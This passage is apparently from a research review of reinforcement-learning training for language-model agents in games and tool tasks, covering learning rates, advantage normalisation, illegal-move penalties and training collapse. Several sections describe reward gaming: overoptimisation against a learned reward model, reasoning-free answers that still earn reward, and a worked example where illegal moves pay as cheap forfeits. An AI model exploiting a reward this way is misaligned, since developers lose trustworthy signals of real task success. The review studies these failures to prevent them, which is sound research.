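Five studies varied the learning rate, the number of steps per batch or both. None reported how often the model broke a rule, so any link between these settings and illegal moves is inferred from the mechanisms above.

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Lian varied the learning rate only for PPO, comparing $10^{-6}$ with a higher rate. At the higher rate, entropy fell faster. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose sooner and reached a higher level, but it also fluctuated more.

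Lian suggests that the pattern holds for policy-gradient training of language models in general, which is plausible, but the comparison covered only one small model. The less stable run was also the more accurate one, which weakens the result as a warning. For a game-playing agent, the choice would depend on whether the fluctuations included malformed answers, which Lian did not count.

Noise in the advantages had a similar effect. When Lian trained with GRPO on groups of two, the training objective swung sharply from step to step. It became smoother with groups of four and eight. Accuracy improved when the group size increased from two to four, but hardly improved beyond that.

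Lian observed that GRPO with a weak KL penalty produced shorter answers, some with no reasoning, that still earned a reward. Lian attributes this to how GRPO averages its loss, which favours short outputs, and found that a larger reward for format countered the tendency. The shortening is policy drift as defined here, because the task did not call for it, but it is not evidence of rule violations, since an answer without reasoning can still be legal.

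A learning rate that is safe under one objective can be far too high under another. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise texts. A learned reward model scored the summaries, and each output's baseline came from the other outputs for the same prompt, much as in GRPO. They compared the usual KL penalty with an entropy bonus that makes no reference to a frozen model:

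$$r_{\text{ent}}=r-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the output, and dividing by it keeps the model from collecting a larger bonus just by writing more.

At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the entropy version overoptimised at all three model sizes, whatever the strength of the bonus, meaning that the reward model's score kept rising while the summaries got worse. At $10^{-7}$, the smallest and largest models trained stably. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed even at $5\times10^{-8}$ and never beat its starting point. With a KL penalty, it trained stably and improved at $10^{-6}$, a rate twenty times higher. The entropy bonus doesn't explain the stable runs either, since the smallest model did about as well at $10^{-7}$ with the bonus set to zero.

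Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to how each term responds as the policy moves. The KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model, whereas the entropy bonus adds more to the reward for an output as it becomes less probable. If both the policy and the reference model give a one-token output a probability of 0.001, the KL term is zero, but the entropy bonus adds $6.9\beta$ to the reward, compared with $0.7\beta$ for an output with a probability of 0.5. In a game, the improbable outputs that the bonus favours would include malformed ones. This is an inference, but it is consistent with Peng and colleagues' toy problem, in which an entropy bonus brought back options that led to no reward.

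They also tested whether tighter clipping could replace the missing pull. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, they narrowed the clipping range to as little as $10^{-4}$, but the divergence between successive policies still grew until the run failed. The overshoot example suggests this result, since clipping limits which samples contribute to the gradient but not where the policy ends up.

Reversing the sign of the entropy term, so that training rewarded confident outputs, prevented the failure in the smallest model at $10^{-6}$ but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. The entropy term therefore seems to be only part of the cause of the instability. Each configuration ran only once, and the middle-sized model was unexpectedly the least stable, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

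The study measured reward, divergence and how often another model preferred the summary. It could not measure illegal moves, because summaries have none. Its reward also came from a learned model, and a policy can drift towards text that such a model scores too highly, whereas a chess program will not score an illegal move as a win. A learning rate that fails in summarisation could therefore be safe in a game where a program computes the reward.

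### One pass over the whole batch

CANOPY, the method in *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), avoids stale data by taking one gradient step on the whole batch and then discarding it. The paper reports training Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications in which an agent writes Python code, runs it and reads the result, for up to 50 turns in training. A run earns a reward of 1 if the final state passes every test and 0 otherwise. There were only 90 training tasks, so the model trained on the same ones repeatedly. Training took 90 steps at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, with 32 rollouts per task, or 2,880 rollouts per step.

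Pu and colleagues use "policy drift" for any movement of the sampling distribution away from the one the update assumes, which is broader than the definition used here. They trace it to four causes:

1. Without a KL penalty, repeated training on the same tasks reinforces a few successful patterns, and the policy narrows.
2. When training splits a batch into several updates, the later updates use data from an older policy.
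3. Averaging the loss within each output before averaging across outputs gives long outputs too little weight. A token in a 1,000-token output counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token output, which steers the policy towards short episodes.
4. Partial rewards, such as the share of tests passed, can pull the policy towards something other than success.

CANOPY counters the first cause with a weak KL penalty ($\beta=10^{-4}$) and the second by making a single pass over each batch. It averages over all the agent's tokens together, so each token counts equally. It rewards only complete success.

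With a single pass over each batch, the importance ratio is always 1, and according to the training logs, clipping never acted in any of the 90 steps. The policy can still change at each step, because training computes the ratio before the update. In the four-move example, the ratio would also be 1 just before the move's probability fell to 0.326. CANOPY avoids stale data but loses whatever protection clipping offers. The learning rate then has to limit the size of each update, and the KL penalty can only correct the policy over later batches.

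Pu and colleagues tested each ingredient by retraining the model with one setting changed at a time. The scores are the percentage of AppWorld's standard test tasks completed, averaged over four evaluation runs.

| Version | Score | Difference | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.5 | – | 0.217 |
| Partial rewards | 77.7 | −1.8 | 0.194 |
| Loss averaged within each output first | 74.1 | −5.4 | 0.140 |
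| Hardest tasks left out | 73.5 | −6.0 | 0.093 |
| No KL penalty | 72.5 | −7.0 | 0.038 |
| 8 rollouts per task instead of 32 | 63.1 | −16.4 | 0.156 |
| Two half-batch updates instead of one | 62.1 | −17.4 | 0.036 |

Splitting a batch into two half-batch updates is a very mild form of reuse. PPO often makes several passes over a batch, but here each rollout contributed to only one update, and the second update used data that was one step old. Even so, this change did more harm than any other.

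Pu and colleagues warn against attributing this result to stale data. Splitting the batch also doubled the number of updates over the run from 90 to 180, halved the number of rollouts behind each gradient and changed Adam's running averages. On average, clipping affected only about 0.15% of tokens, and the divergence between the sampling and updated policies was tiny, so the data were hardly stale by the usual measures. The total change in the policy is at least as plausible a cause, since twice as many steps at the same learning rate can move the policy about twice as far. Halving the learning rate along with the minibatch size would be one way to test this. Wang and colleagues' staleness test in ARLArena, described later with the stabilisation methods, examines the effect of stale data more directly.

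Pu and colleagues ran each version only once. They estimate evaluation noise at about half a point, which makes the two largest losses hard to dismiss, but this estimate doesn't cover variation between training runs. The run with eight rollouts per task also trained on a quarter as much data, so its loss of 16.4 points isn't purely an effect of group size.

The entropy figures support the idea that the policy narrowed. The run without a KL penalty learned almost identically to the full method for the first half of training. After about step 70, its entropy collapsed and its score on the development tasks levelled off. By the last step, its gradient norm had reached 47,000, compared with less than 0.1 in every other run. The half-batch run ended with almost the same entropy but scored ten points lower, so narrowing can't be the whole explanation. All the versions earned at least 0.93 of the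 maximum reward on the training tasks, so the training reward curve alone showed little difference between the best run and the worst.

In AppWorld, the closest thing to a rule violation is code that fails to run or a request that an application rejects. Pu and colleagues don't report how often either happened. A narrower policy might even break fewer rules, if the actions it settled on were legal.

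The server running the applications mattered about as much as the algorithm. Some episodes failed because the server crashed, not because the agent made a mistake. Similar runs levelled off at a score of about 47 before Pu and colleagues stabilised the server and excluded such episodes, and comparable methods later reached 73 to 74. They cannot tell how much of the gain came from removing false failures and how much from losing fewer episodes. If a game program crashed and recorded a loss, training would likewise penalise any legal moves the model had just played.

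### Step size and noise

Beukman and colleagues offer a more general explanation of why changing the policy too much on each batch can hurt, even when clipping rarely takes effect. They treat all the updates between one round of play and the next as a single large step. A batch gives only a rough estimate of which direction improves the policy, and if the step is too large for the accuracy of that estimate, the policy jumps around a good solution without settling on it. The remedies are to take smaller steps or to collect more data for each one.

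The experiments used small neural networks, not language models. Most used a three-layer network that controlled 512 simulated bodies, each moving to a goal. The experiments varied the length of the large step by using a version of PPO in which clipping compares the current policy with an average of earlier ones. The older that average is, the more it restrains changes to the policy.

When the average was only about 8 gradient steps old, performance levelled off early, although gradients and policy changes stayed large. None of the five learning rates tested, from $10^{-5}$ to $3\times10^{-3}$, made up for the weak restraint from such a recent average. In another test, an agent that had stopped improving with an average about 16 steps old was switched to one about 256 steps old. It began to learn again at once and reached the level of agents that had used the older average throughout. This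 suggests that the network had not lost its ability to learn, contrary to some other explanations of stalled training. The reverse switch made a good agent worse.

Beukman and colleagues compared 1, 2, 4 and 32 update epochs. More epochs made an early plateau more likely when restraint was weak, while too few made learning slow when restraint was strong. Whether a given number of epochs is safe therefore depends on the strength of the restraint. Using more rollouts per batch also allowed weaker restraint.

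These results seem to conflict with CANOPY's on two points. The first is the learning rate. In Beukman and colleagues' experiments, adjusting it could not fix updates that moved the policy too far, but in CANOPY it is the main limit on the size of an update. The difference is probably due to the number of gradient steps. Over many steps on one batch, the policy keeps moving until clipping holds it back, so the strength of the clipping largely determines how far the policy moves. With a single step, clipping never takes effect, and the learning rate determines the distance.

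Beukman and colleagues recommend adding minibatches as the batch grows, while keeping the minibatch size and learning rate fixed. Splitting the batch in two was the most harmful change in CANOPY, but that run took more updates on the same amount of data, whereas Beukman and colleagues add updates only when they also add data. With their recipe, and larger minibatches to save time, they scaled training on a varied set of physics puzzles from about 2,000 parallel copies of the environment to more than a million. Performance kept improving for up to a trillion steps of play, while the original set-up had stalled after about five billion.

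Beukman and colleagues measured success rates and returns in tasks with frequent rewards and left sparse rewards to future work, so they did not test games that reward only a win. A moving body also has no illegal actions. The plateaus therefore show that long, noisy steps can limit performance, but they do not show how those steps affect rule-following.

*Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (Riesen and von Niederhäusern, 2026) trained an agent to plan how to solve tasks such as adding up a long list. At each turn, the agent chose to split the list, add up the parts, merge results, go back or stop. It could break the rules by choosing an invalid action, which earned −0.1, while a correct final answer earned 1. The agent was a PPO network with two layers of 64 units, separate from the language model that would carry out the operations. Training only simulated the language model, by drawing success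 or failure at random with probabilities measured on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

They tried 5, 8 and 10 update epochs per batch. Eight worked best, while ten made training unstable on some tasks and brought almost no gain on the others. When they doubled the run from about 262,000 steps to 524,000, the agent collapsed on several tasks. They suggest the learning rate may have fallen too slowly in the longer run. Their final schedule raised the learning rate during the first tenth of training and then lowered it steadily from $5\times10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$.

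They found that a fixed, narrow clipping range led to destructive updates early in training, and that widening $\varepsilon$ from 0.15 to 0.30 over the run gave more consistent results. This is surprising if clipping simply restrains updates. They don't explain the mechanism, but narrow clipping may drop some samples much sooner than others and leave the update lopsided, as in the GRPO example with three losses and a draw.

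Riesen and von Niederhäusern do not report how many invalid actions the agent chose at 5, 8 and 10 epochs, so it is unclear whether it chose more invalid actions in the unstable runs or just worse plans. Counting them would have been easy, because the environment already recognises and penalises invalid actions.

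## Reward scale and the penalty for an illegal move

Riesen and von Niederhäusern's planning agent lost 0.1 for an invalid action and earned 1 for a correct answer. Multiplying both numbers by ten would keep their ratio, but raising only the penalty would make it larger relative to the reward. The training program can also normalise the advantages, as GRPO does within each group. Depending on the method, normalisation can cancel, weaken or greatly amplify the effect of a change in the rewards.

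### Multiplying every reward by a constant

In GRPO, a constant factor $c>0$ cancels because the group's mean and standard deviation grow by the same factor as the rewards:

$$\frac{cR_i-c\bar R}{c\,\sigma_R}=\frac{c\,(R_i-\bar R)}{c\,\sigma_R}=\hat A_i$$

A group therefore produces the same update whether a win earns 1 or 10, as long as every other reward changes in proportion. Most programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the two updates differ very slightly.

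Adding the same amount to every reward in a group has no effect either, since subtracting the mean removes it. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes models that hold different pieces of information and ask each other for what they lack. Each speaking turn lowers the reward by 0.05, but this penalty applies to every candidate in a group, so it cancels. An invalid request, such as asking for something already in the model's own briefing, lowers the reward by a further 0.10, which does affect training because only some candidates make invalid requests. In a game, a fixed penalty per turn would cancel only if all the rollouts in a group lasted the same number of turns.

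PPO behaves differently, because programs that apply it to language models usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward, as Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi note in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). If the game's rewards are ten times as large, the total becomes

$$10r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=10\left(r-\frac{\beta}{10}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

Multiplying the game reward by 10 while keeping the KL coefficient $\beta$ fixed is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by 10 and multiplying the whole objective by 10. With $\beta=0.2$, a policy with a divergence of 2 from the reference model incurs a KL penalty of 0.4, which is substantial relative to a win worth 1 but minor relative to a win worth 10. Without normalisation, the overall factor of 10 also makes the gradient ten times as large.

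*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual GRPO objective, which keeps the KL penalty outside the reward. Standardising the advantages keeps the balance between the reward term and the KL penalty steady when the scale of the rewards changes. *Agentic-TTT*, which trains a model to choose among tools for adapting its own parameters, uses a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so large differences in reward stay large and the scale of the rewards affects the balance.

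| Method | Where the KL penalty enters | Effect of tenfold rewards |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with standardised advantages | The loss | None |
| GRPO that only subtracts the mean | The loss | Advantages ten times as large, KL penalty worth a tenth as much |
| PPO without normalisation | The reward | Gradient from the game ten times as large, KL penalty worth a tenth as much |
| PPO with normalised advantages | The reward | Advantages of similar size, KL penalty worth a tenth as much |

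An adaptive KL controller can partly offset this by raising $\beta$ when the policy diverges more than the target allows. Garcia Segura and colleagues used one with an initial $\beta=0.2$ and a target divergence of 6. With larger rewards, the KL penalty would constrain the policy less at first, and the controller would then strengthen the penalty.

Larger rewards also give a PPO critic larger values to predict. Early in training, when its predictions are close to zero, multiplying the rewards by ten makes its errors ten times as large, its squared error a hundred times as large, and the gradient of that squared error ten times as large. Normalising the advantages keeps the policy's gradient the same size, so the critic's share of each update grows. This matters for language models because the critic is often an extra output on the same network that generates the moves.

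In experiments by Garcia Segura and colleagues, this problem came from long games rather than large rewards. They trained a two-billion-parameter model on repeated two-player games in which each move is a single token, such as C or D for cooperating or defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. One agent, the "shaper", updated its parameters only after 100 rounds, so that it could learn to influence how its opponent learned. Its critic had to predict anything from the reward of one round to the total of a hundred. At the default settings, the critic's initial loss exceeded the policy's by orders of magnitude, training became unstable, and some agents learned to produce illegal tokens. In response, the researchers cut the critic's weight in the loss from 0.2 to 0.001 in most experiments.

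The study suggests that the agents produced illegal tokens because doing so made the returns easier to predict. But the critic's loss has no term that rewards the policy for choosing predictable moves. Large critic updates may instead have disturbed the parameters the critic shares with the policy. The study doesn't test either explanation.

### How the penalty changes the advantages

GRPO's reward normalization does not cancel a change to the penalty alone. Suppose the model plays eight rollouts from one position. One wins and earns 1, four lose legally and earn 0, and three end in a violation and earn $-p$.

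| Penalty $p$ | Advantage of the win | Of a legal loss | Of a violation | Gap between win and legal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.62 | −0.25 | −0.54 | 2.87 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 0.38 | −1.13 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.73 | −1.29 | 0.20 |

With a penalty of 0.1, the update mainly separates the win from everything else. Raising the penalty to 10 makes it mainly separate legal play from violations, and a legal loss then receives almost as much credit as the win. The four losses together account for about three quarters of the positive advantage in the group.

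In this group, a legal loss gets a positive advantage when $p$ exceeds one third, because the penalties then add up to more than the win and make the group's mean negative. Raising $p$ from 1 to 10 does little more to discourage violations. It moves their advantage from −1.13 to −1.29, and no penalty could take it below −1.30 in this group.

The distortion disappears when a group contains no violations. A group with one win and seven legal losses has advantages of 2.65 and −0.38 whatever the penalty is. But a single violation brings the distortion back. With one win, six legal losses and one violation at $p=10$, the advantages are 0.63, 0.33 and −2.63. While violations remain common, a large penalty can therefore reinforce losing play that later training has to undo.

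Small penalties have the opposite problem in groups without a win. Suppose five rollouts lose legally and three break a rule, with $p=0.1$. The advantages are 0.77 for the losses and −1.29 for the violations, and they would be the same at $p=10$. When a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages independent of the size of the difference between them. Early in training, when wins are rare, a small penalty therefore has as much effect in GRPO as a large one. That may suit a model that still has to learn the rules, but it means that choosing a small penalty does not limit its influence in these groups. Subtracting only the mean, as in *Agentic-TTT*, would give advantages of about 0.04 and −0.06 at $p=0.1$.

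Girgis and colleagues analyse the general problem. If training adds the task reward and the penalty together and then standardises the sum, both share one denominator, and changing the penalty's weight also changes the effective weight of the task reward. In the eight-rollout example, that effective weight is 0.95 at $p=0.1$, 0.50 at $p=1$ and 0.07 at $p=10$. Their remedy is to standardise each part separately before combining them:

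$$\hat A_i=\lambda_R\,\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}-\lambda_C\,\frac{C_i-\operatorname{mean}(C)}{\operatorname{std}(C)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the task reward of rollout $i$, $C_i$ is 1 if the rollout breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_C$ are the two weights. If all the rollouts earn the same task reward, the first term is zero and the second keeps the weight the developer set. With $\lambda_C=0.1$, the group without a win would have advantages of 0.08 and −0.13. In this method the weights add up to 1, so a heavier penalty still reduces the task reward's weight, but by a known amount that doesn't depend on the mix of results in the group.

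The method also adjusts the penalty during training. The developer sets a target, such as violations in 1% of episodes, and the penalty's weight rises while the measured rate is above the target and falls while it is below. The developer therefore doesn't have to guess a single value of $p$ that suits the agent both early in training, when it often breaks rules, and later, when it rarely does.

Girgis and colleagues tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid with lava on a fifth of the tiles, on a driving benchmark and on maths problems. Standardising the parts separately made learning more stable on the grid, and the method reduced constraint violations across the three tasks without lowering performance. But stepping on lava is a legal move with a penalty, so the grid experiment is evidence about controlling penalties, not directly about illegal moves.

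A simpler safeguard is to cap the total penalty. In *Agentic-TTT*, the environment rejects an invalid action but leaves the state unchanged, so without a penalty an agent could repeat it without affecting its final score. Each rejected action therefore subtracts 0.075 from the reward, where a correct answer is worth 1, and the total penalty cannot exceed 0.30. *Agentic-TTT* keeps this limit low because a larger penalty might overwhelm the task reward or discourage the agent from using its tools at all. The second concern resembles the valid action suppression that Zabounidis and colleagues describe. However, the agent reaches the cap after four rejected actions, so any further ones in the same rollout go unpenalized.

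### When breaking a rule pays

A penalty can also be too small compared with the cost of losing. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss costs 1, and an illegal move forfeits the game at a cost of 0.5. A player who loses with probability $L$ and otherwise wins can expect $1-2L$ from playing on. Forfeiting is better when

$$1-2L<-0.5,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad L>0.75$$

If the penalty for a forfeit is $f$, the threshold is $(1+f)/2$. When this penalty equals the penalty for a loss, the threshold reaches 1 and the agent never gains by making an illegal move.

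This threshold applies to each position separately, so a model that wins most of its games can still gain by breaking the rules in its worst positions. For example, 30 of every 100 games might reach a position with a 90% chance of losing, where playing on is worth −0.8 and forfeiting is worth −0.5. A model that learned to make an illegal move as a way of resigning all 30 games would raise its average reward by 0.09 per game, while its violation rate rose from zero to 30% of games.

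GRPO would reinforce forfeiting by illegal move if a forfeit scores better than a legal loss. If eight rollouts from a bad position produce one win, five legal losses and two forfeits, the advantages could be 2.50 for the win, −0.58 for each loss and 0.19 for each forfeit, so the forfeits become more likely. The update also strengthens the winning line, and if the model learns to win often enough, forfeits will score below the group average and become less likely. A weak model facing a strong opponent is most at risk, because its rollouts may contain many illegal moves and very few wins.

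Penalizing a violation more heavily than the worst legal result removes this incentive. *EpiAgent* (2026), which trains agents through self-play in poker, gives a player −3 for a malformed or illegal response and ends the episode at once. In standard Kuhn poker, a three-card game used in the study, a player can lose at most two chips. If the rewards are in chips, breaking a rule is always worse than losing the hand.

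In Connect Four, every legal move sometimes lets the opponent win immediately. If an illegal move carried a penalty of 0.1 and lost the player only the turn, not the game, it could be the best move available. Letting the player try again without passing the turn would remove this advantage.

Garcia Segura and colleagues set the penalty for an illegal token one unit below the lowest payoff in each game. It was −1 in the prisoner's dilemma, where the worst legal payoff is 0, and −6 in the game of Chicken, where two players who both refuse to swerve lose 5 each. An illegal token therefore earned less than any legal move, whatever the opponent did in that round. Under the default settings, some agents, both ordinary learners and shapers, still learned to produce many illegal tokens. The likely cause is the training process, since the penalty left agents no incentive to break the rules.

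Training became stable after the researchers lowered the learning rate, reduced the update epochs to one and rescaled the rewards. They made these changes together, so their relative importance is unknown. In evaluations after training, illegal tokens still made up about 2% of actions in the prisoner's dilemma, 1% in Chicken and 0.1% in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

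If one player produces an illegal token and the other plays legally, the training program penalizes the offender and discards the other player's transition (the record of its move and reward). Counting the round as a win for the legal player would reward whatever move it happened to make. Discarding transitions does reduce the training data. If an opponent played illegally in a fifth of the rounds, a player who always played legally would lose a fifth of its training examples.

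The program also leaves these rounds out of both players' game histories, so neither can react to them later. The reported payoffs cover only rounds in which both players followed the rules. For example, a shaper's average of 3.96 in the prisoner's dilemma does not include the penalties for its own illegal tokens.

### Penalties in household and shopping tasks

Violations can be very rare even when the penalty is very small. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on ALFWorld and WebShop with a method that judges each action by whether it leads to a state from which other rollouts did better. The reward was 10 for success and 0 for failure, with a penalty of 0.1 for an invalid action, a hundredth of the reward for success. The count of invalid actions includes both outputs that the parser could not read and actions that the environment rejected.

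| Environment | Invalid actions over all of training | Over the last 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.33% | 0.04% |
| WebShop | 1.69% | 0.13% |

These figures don't show that the penalty caused the low rates. The prompt listed the actions available at each step, which makes legality much easier, and the study gives no invalid-action rate for a run without the penalty. Standardisation may still have helped such a small penalty to matter, because when no rollout succeeds, it gives a small penalty the same effect as a large one. When a rollout does succeed, training hardly distinguishes a violation from a legal loss. With the same ratio in the eight-rollout example, their advantages are −0.40 and −0.37. PGPO standardises over steps taken from the same state, not over whole rollouts, but the algebra is the same.

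Zheng, Sun and colleagues also tested a harsher penalty for failure. They used GiGPO, an earlier method that combines GRPO's whole-episode advantage with a comparison of actions that different rollouts took in the same state. When a failed episode received a reward of −10 instead of 0, success fell from 90.2% to 50.5% on familiar ALFWorld tasks and from 84.8% to 39.4% on unfamiliar ones. They conclude that making failures easier to tell apart helps only if the extra distinctions are well calibrated.

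GiGPO's discounting is a likely cause of the drop, though the study did not isolate it. If the only possible rewards are 10 for success and 0 for failure, changing the 0 to −10 leaves every standardised advantage for a whole episode the same, because scale and constant shifts cancel. But GiGPO also compares individual actions, using discounted returns that shrink by 5% for each step between the action and the end of the episode. A failure worth 0 gives a return of 0 at every step, while a failure worth −10 after 50 steps gives −10 at the last step but only about −0.8 at the first, so an action looks better simply because the agent took it early. The study reports no invalid-action rate for the harsher reward, so the run may have produced more violations or just worse plans.

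Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, compared three penalty sizes for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. A penalty of one tenth of the success reward destabilised training, one fortieth gave a clear improvement, and one hundredth gave the same performance as no penalty. They report this comparison in a single line, without training curves, so it isn't clear whether the unstable run produced more invalid actions.

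The penalty in this study applies to any step whose observation repeats an earlier one in the same episode, so it targets violations only indirectly. In ALFWorld, every action that the current state does not allow returns the text "Nothing happens." The first such message is new and incurs no penalty, but each later one does, even if a different action caused it. In WebShop, the environment ignores an unavailable action and returns the same page, so even the first one incurs the penalty. Legal actions can also incur it, for example when the agent goes back to a cupboard it has already searched.

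Early in training, around step 25, the agent trained without the penalty repeated about 70% of its observations, or roughly 33 per episode. If penalties add up over an episode, the penalties for that many repeats would total 3.3 times the success reward when each is one tenth of that reward, 0.8 times when each is one fortieth, and 0.3 times when each is one hundredth. At the highest setting, the success reward would be small compared with the total penalty, which may explain the instability.

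*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) tested penalty weights from 100 to 1,000 in a control task with no language model. A weight of 100 gave the policy too little signal to reach the required final state, while 1,000 made the gradients so variable that training became unstable. The researchers chose 350. These values do not transfer to other tasks, but the usable range may often be this narrow.

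Dupty and colleagues trained two agents for 100 steps with the same settings and random seed, one with the penalty at one fortieth and one without it. They then tested both on the same 128 episodes in familiar ALFWorld scenes.

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Actions that the current state allowed | 68.0% | 82.4% |
| Violations after the first, per episode | 9.87 | 4.65 |
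| Violations followed by an allowed action | 47.2% | 59.9% |

Results in unfamiliar scenes were similar. Each setting had only one training run, so chance could account for part of the difference, but the gap in violations is large and appears in both sets of scenes. Violations also became less common during training without the penalty. The share of steps that returned "Nothing happens" fell from 45.7% around step 25 to 31.3% around step 100. With the penalty, it fell from 40.2% to 20.2%.

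The difference in violations was no longer clear after full training. Dupty and colleagues compared their 300-step agent with a GiGPO agent they trained without the penalty for repeats. In familiar scenes, 97.4% of their agent's actions were allowed, against 98.0% for GiGPO, and their counts imply 41 violations against 37. Their agent repeated a failed action 10 times, against 19 for GiGPO. This fits the design of the penalty, which discourages repeated failures but does not apply to the agent's first illegal action in an episode.

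## Collapse over many turns, and choosing which games to train on

The repeated failures that Dupty and colleagues penalized show how one mistake can lead to the next. In a game of many turns, each action changes the position and the text that the model reads before its next action. Wang and colleagues give an example from RAGEN, in which a model with half a billion parameters faced this Sokoban room:

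```
######
#__###
#O####
#X___#
#_P__#
######
```

The player P has to push the box X onto the target O, and # marks a wall. Moving left and then up would have solved the puzzle. Instead, the model moved right, tried to move down into a wall, and moved back left. Its next prompt showed the same room, but it had used three more of its ten actions.

A legal mistake can do more lasting damage than an illegal move. In a box-pushing puzzle such as Sokoban, once a push makes the room unsolvable, good and bad actions earn about the same reward.

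Dupty and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how violations cluster. Suppose a violation follows an allowed action with probability $p$ and follows another violation with probability $q$. The long-run share of violations is then $p/(p+1-q)$. In their run without the penalty, 32.0% of actions were violations, and an allowed action followed 47.2% of those. This gives $p\approx0.22$ and $q\approx0.53$, so the agent was more than twice as likely to break a rule after a violation as after an allowed action. Some of that gap may be due to harder positions rather than one violation causing the next.

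Training may be slow to teach the model to recover from rule violations. As violations become rarer, fewer prompts contain one, so the model gets less practice at continuing from them. Updates made in ordinary positions can still affect its behaviour after a violation.

### When a failed move stays in the transcript

Gumaan measured how a recorded failure affects the chance of repeating it. If $C$ is the transcript so far, $a$ the failed move and $o$ the game's reply, the corrective gain is

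$$G=\log\pi(a\mid C)-\log\pi(a\mid C,a,o)$$

The gain is positive if the record makes the failed move less likely and negative if it makes the move more likely. The model gets the same position both times, so only the record differs.

For Sokoban, Gumaan used RAGEN's own prompt format and its two default models, Qwen2.5-Instruct with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Each model gave one action per turn without reasoning. Most failed moves came from altering a correct one, for example by reversing its direction or replacing "Up" with "North". Gumaan counts an unknown word such as "North" as illegal, but this report defines it as malformed.

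| Model | Failed move | Positions | Gain (95% interval) | Typical change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Illegal | 45 | −2.08 (−3.24 to −0.97) | 8 times as likely |
| 0.5 billion | Legal push that makes the room unsolvable | 15 | 0.63 (−0.26 to 1.47) | About half as likely |
| 1.5 billion | Illegal | 45 | −3.82 (−5.54 to −2.22) | 46 times as likely |
| 1.5 billion | Legal push that makes the room unsolvable | 15 | 0.50 (0.29 to 0.75) | About 0.6 times as likely |

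The last column converts the average gain into a ratio. RAGEN's own feedback produced slightly larger increases for illegal moves. A neutral reply, "Move received.", had almost the same effect as a message that the move had failed. The increase therefore seems to come from the move appearing in the text, and telling the models that it had failed made little difference.

The ratios are large partly because the models were very unlikely to play most of the test moves. As noted earlier, the record tends to make a likely mistake less likely. Rollouts contain both likely and unlikely mistakes because their actions are sampled from the policy. How the two effects balance during training is unknown.

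Deleting the failure from the transcript did not help in Gumaan's test games. After a deletion, 94% of two small models' failures exactly repeated an earlier failed move, compared with 72% when the record stayed. The models always chose their most probable token, so the same prompt produced the same mistake. Blocking previously failed moves stopped nearly all exact repeats, but the share of illegal moves fell only from 81% to 79% because the models chose other illegal moves.

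Gumaan had planned to train the two models on Sokoban and measure the gain again, but lacked the computing power. The study therefore measures the gain in these models only before that training. The closest evidence of how reinforcement learning changes the gain comes from five published checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter model OLMo 2. Training on preferences between answers removed most of the negative gain, while a later stage of general reinforcement learning changed it by only −0.03.

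*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) tested 12 language models on Chinese-chess endgames. When the models had to track the board from the list of moves, rejected moves made up 33.3% of their calls in failed trials and 6.7% in successful ones. The share in failed trials was already 29.1% in the first quarter of the game, so most of these errors did not build up as play went on.

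### How agents collapsed in RAGEN

RAGEN was an early systematic study of reinforcement learning that rewards whole games instead of single answers. Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, Frozen Lake and Bandit, and a three-billion-parameter model on WebShop. In Bandit, the model chooses once between two options named Phoenix and Dragon. Phoenix always gives a reward of 0.15, while Dragon gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, so Dragon is better on average. Training ran for up to 200 rounds of play and updating, or 100 on WebShop.

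| Task | Method that stayed stable longer | Spread of rewards in the PPO run | Spike in gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | PPO | Lowest near step 70, before the average reward peaked at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Sokoban | PPO | Fell together with the average reward near step 10 | Step 110 |
| Frozen Lake | GRPO | Fell sharply at step 40, while the average reward held until step 90 | Step 90 |
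| WebShop | Neither collapsed | – | – |

Wang and colleagues suggest that PPO's critic smooths the advantage estimates, which delays collapse. In their version of Frozen Lake, the player moves in the intended direction only a third of the time, which makes the value of a position hard to predict and may explain why PPO did worse there. They attribute the stability of training on WebShop to the model's existing language ability and high initial rewards. The shorter WebShop run may also have helped, since the gradient on Bandit did not spike until step 170.

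They treat a shrinking spread of rewards and erratic entropy as early warnings of collapse. Once the gradient norm spiked, recovery was unlikely. The spread does not always fall before the average reward does, as the Sokoban row shows.

Wang and colleagues call the underlying pattern the "Echo Trap". Training rewards a line of reasoning that happened to work, so the model uses it more often, and the next batch contains more examples of it to reinforce. In Bandit, the untrained model produced reasoning about what dragons and phoenixes might stand for. By step 150, its outputs were nearly identical statements that it would choose Dragon, with no reason given.

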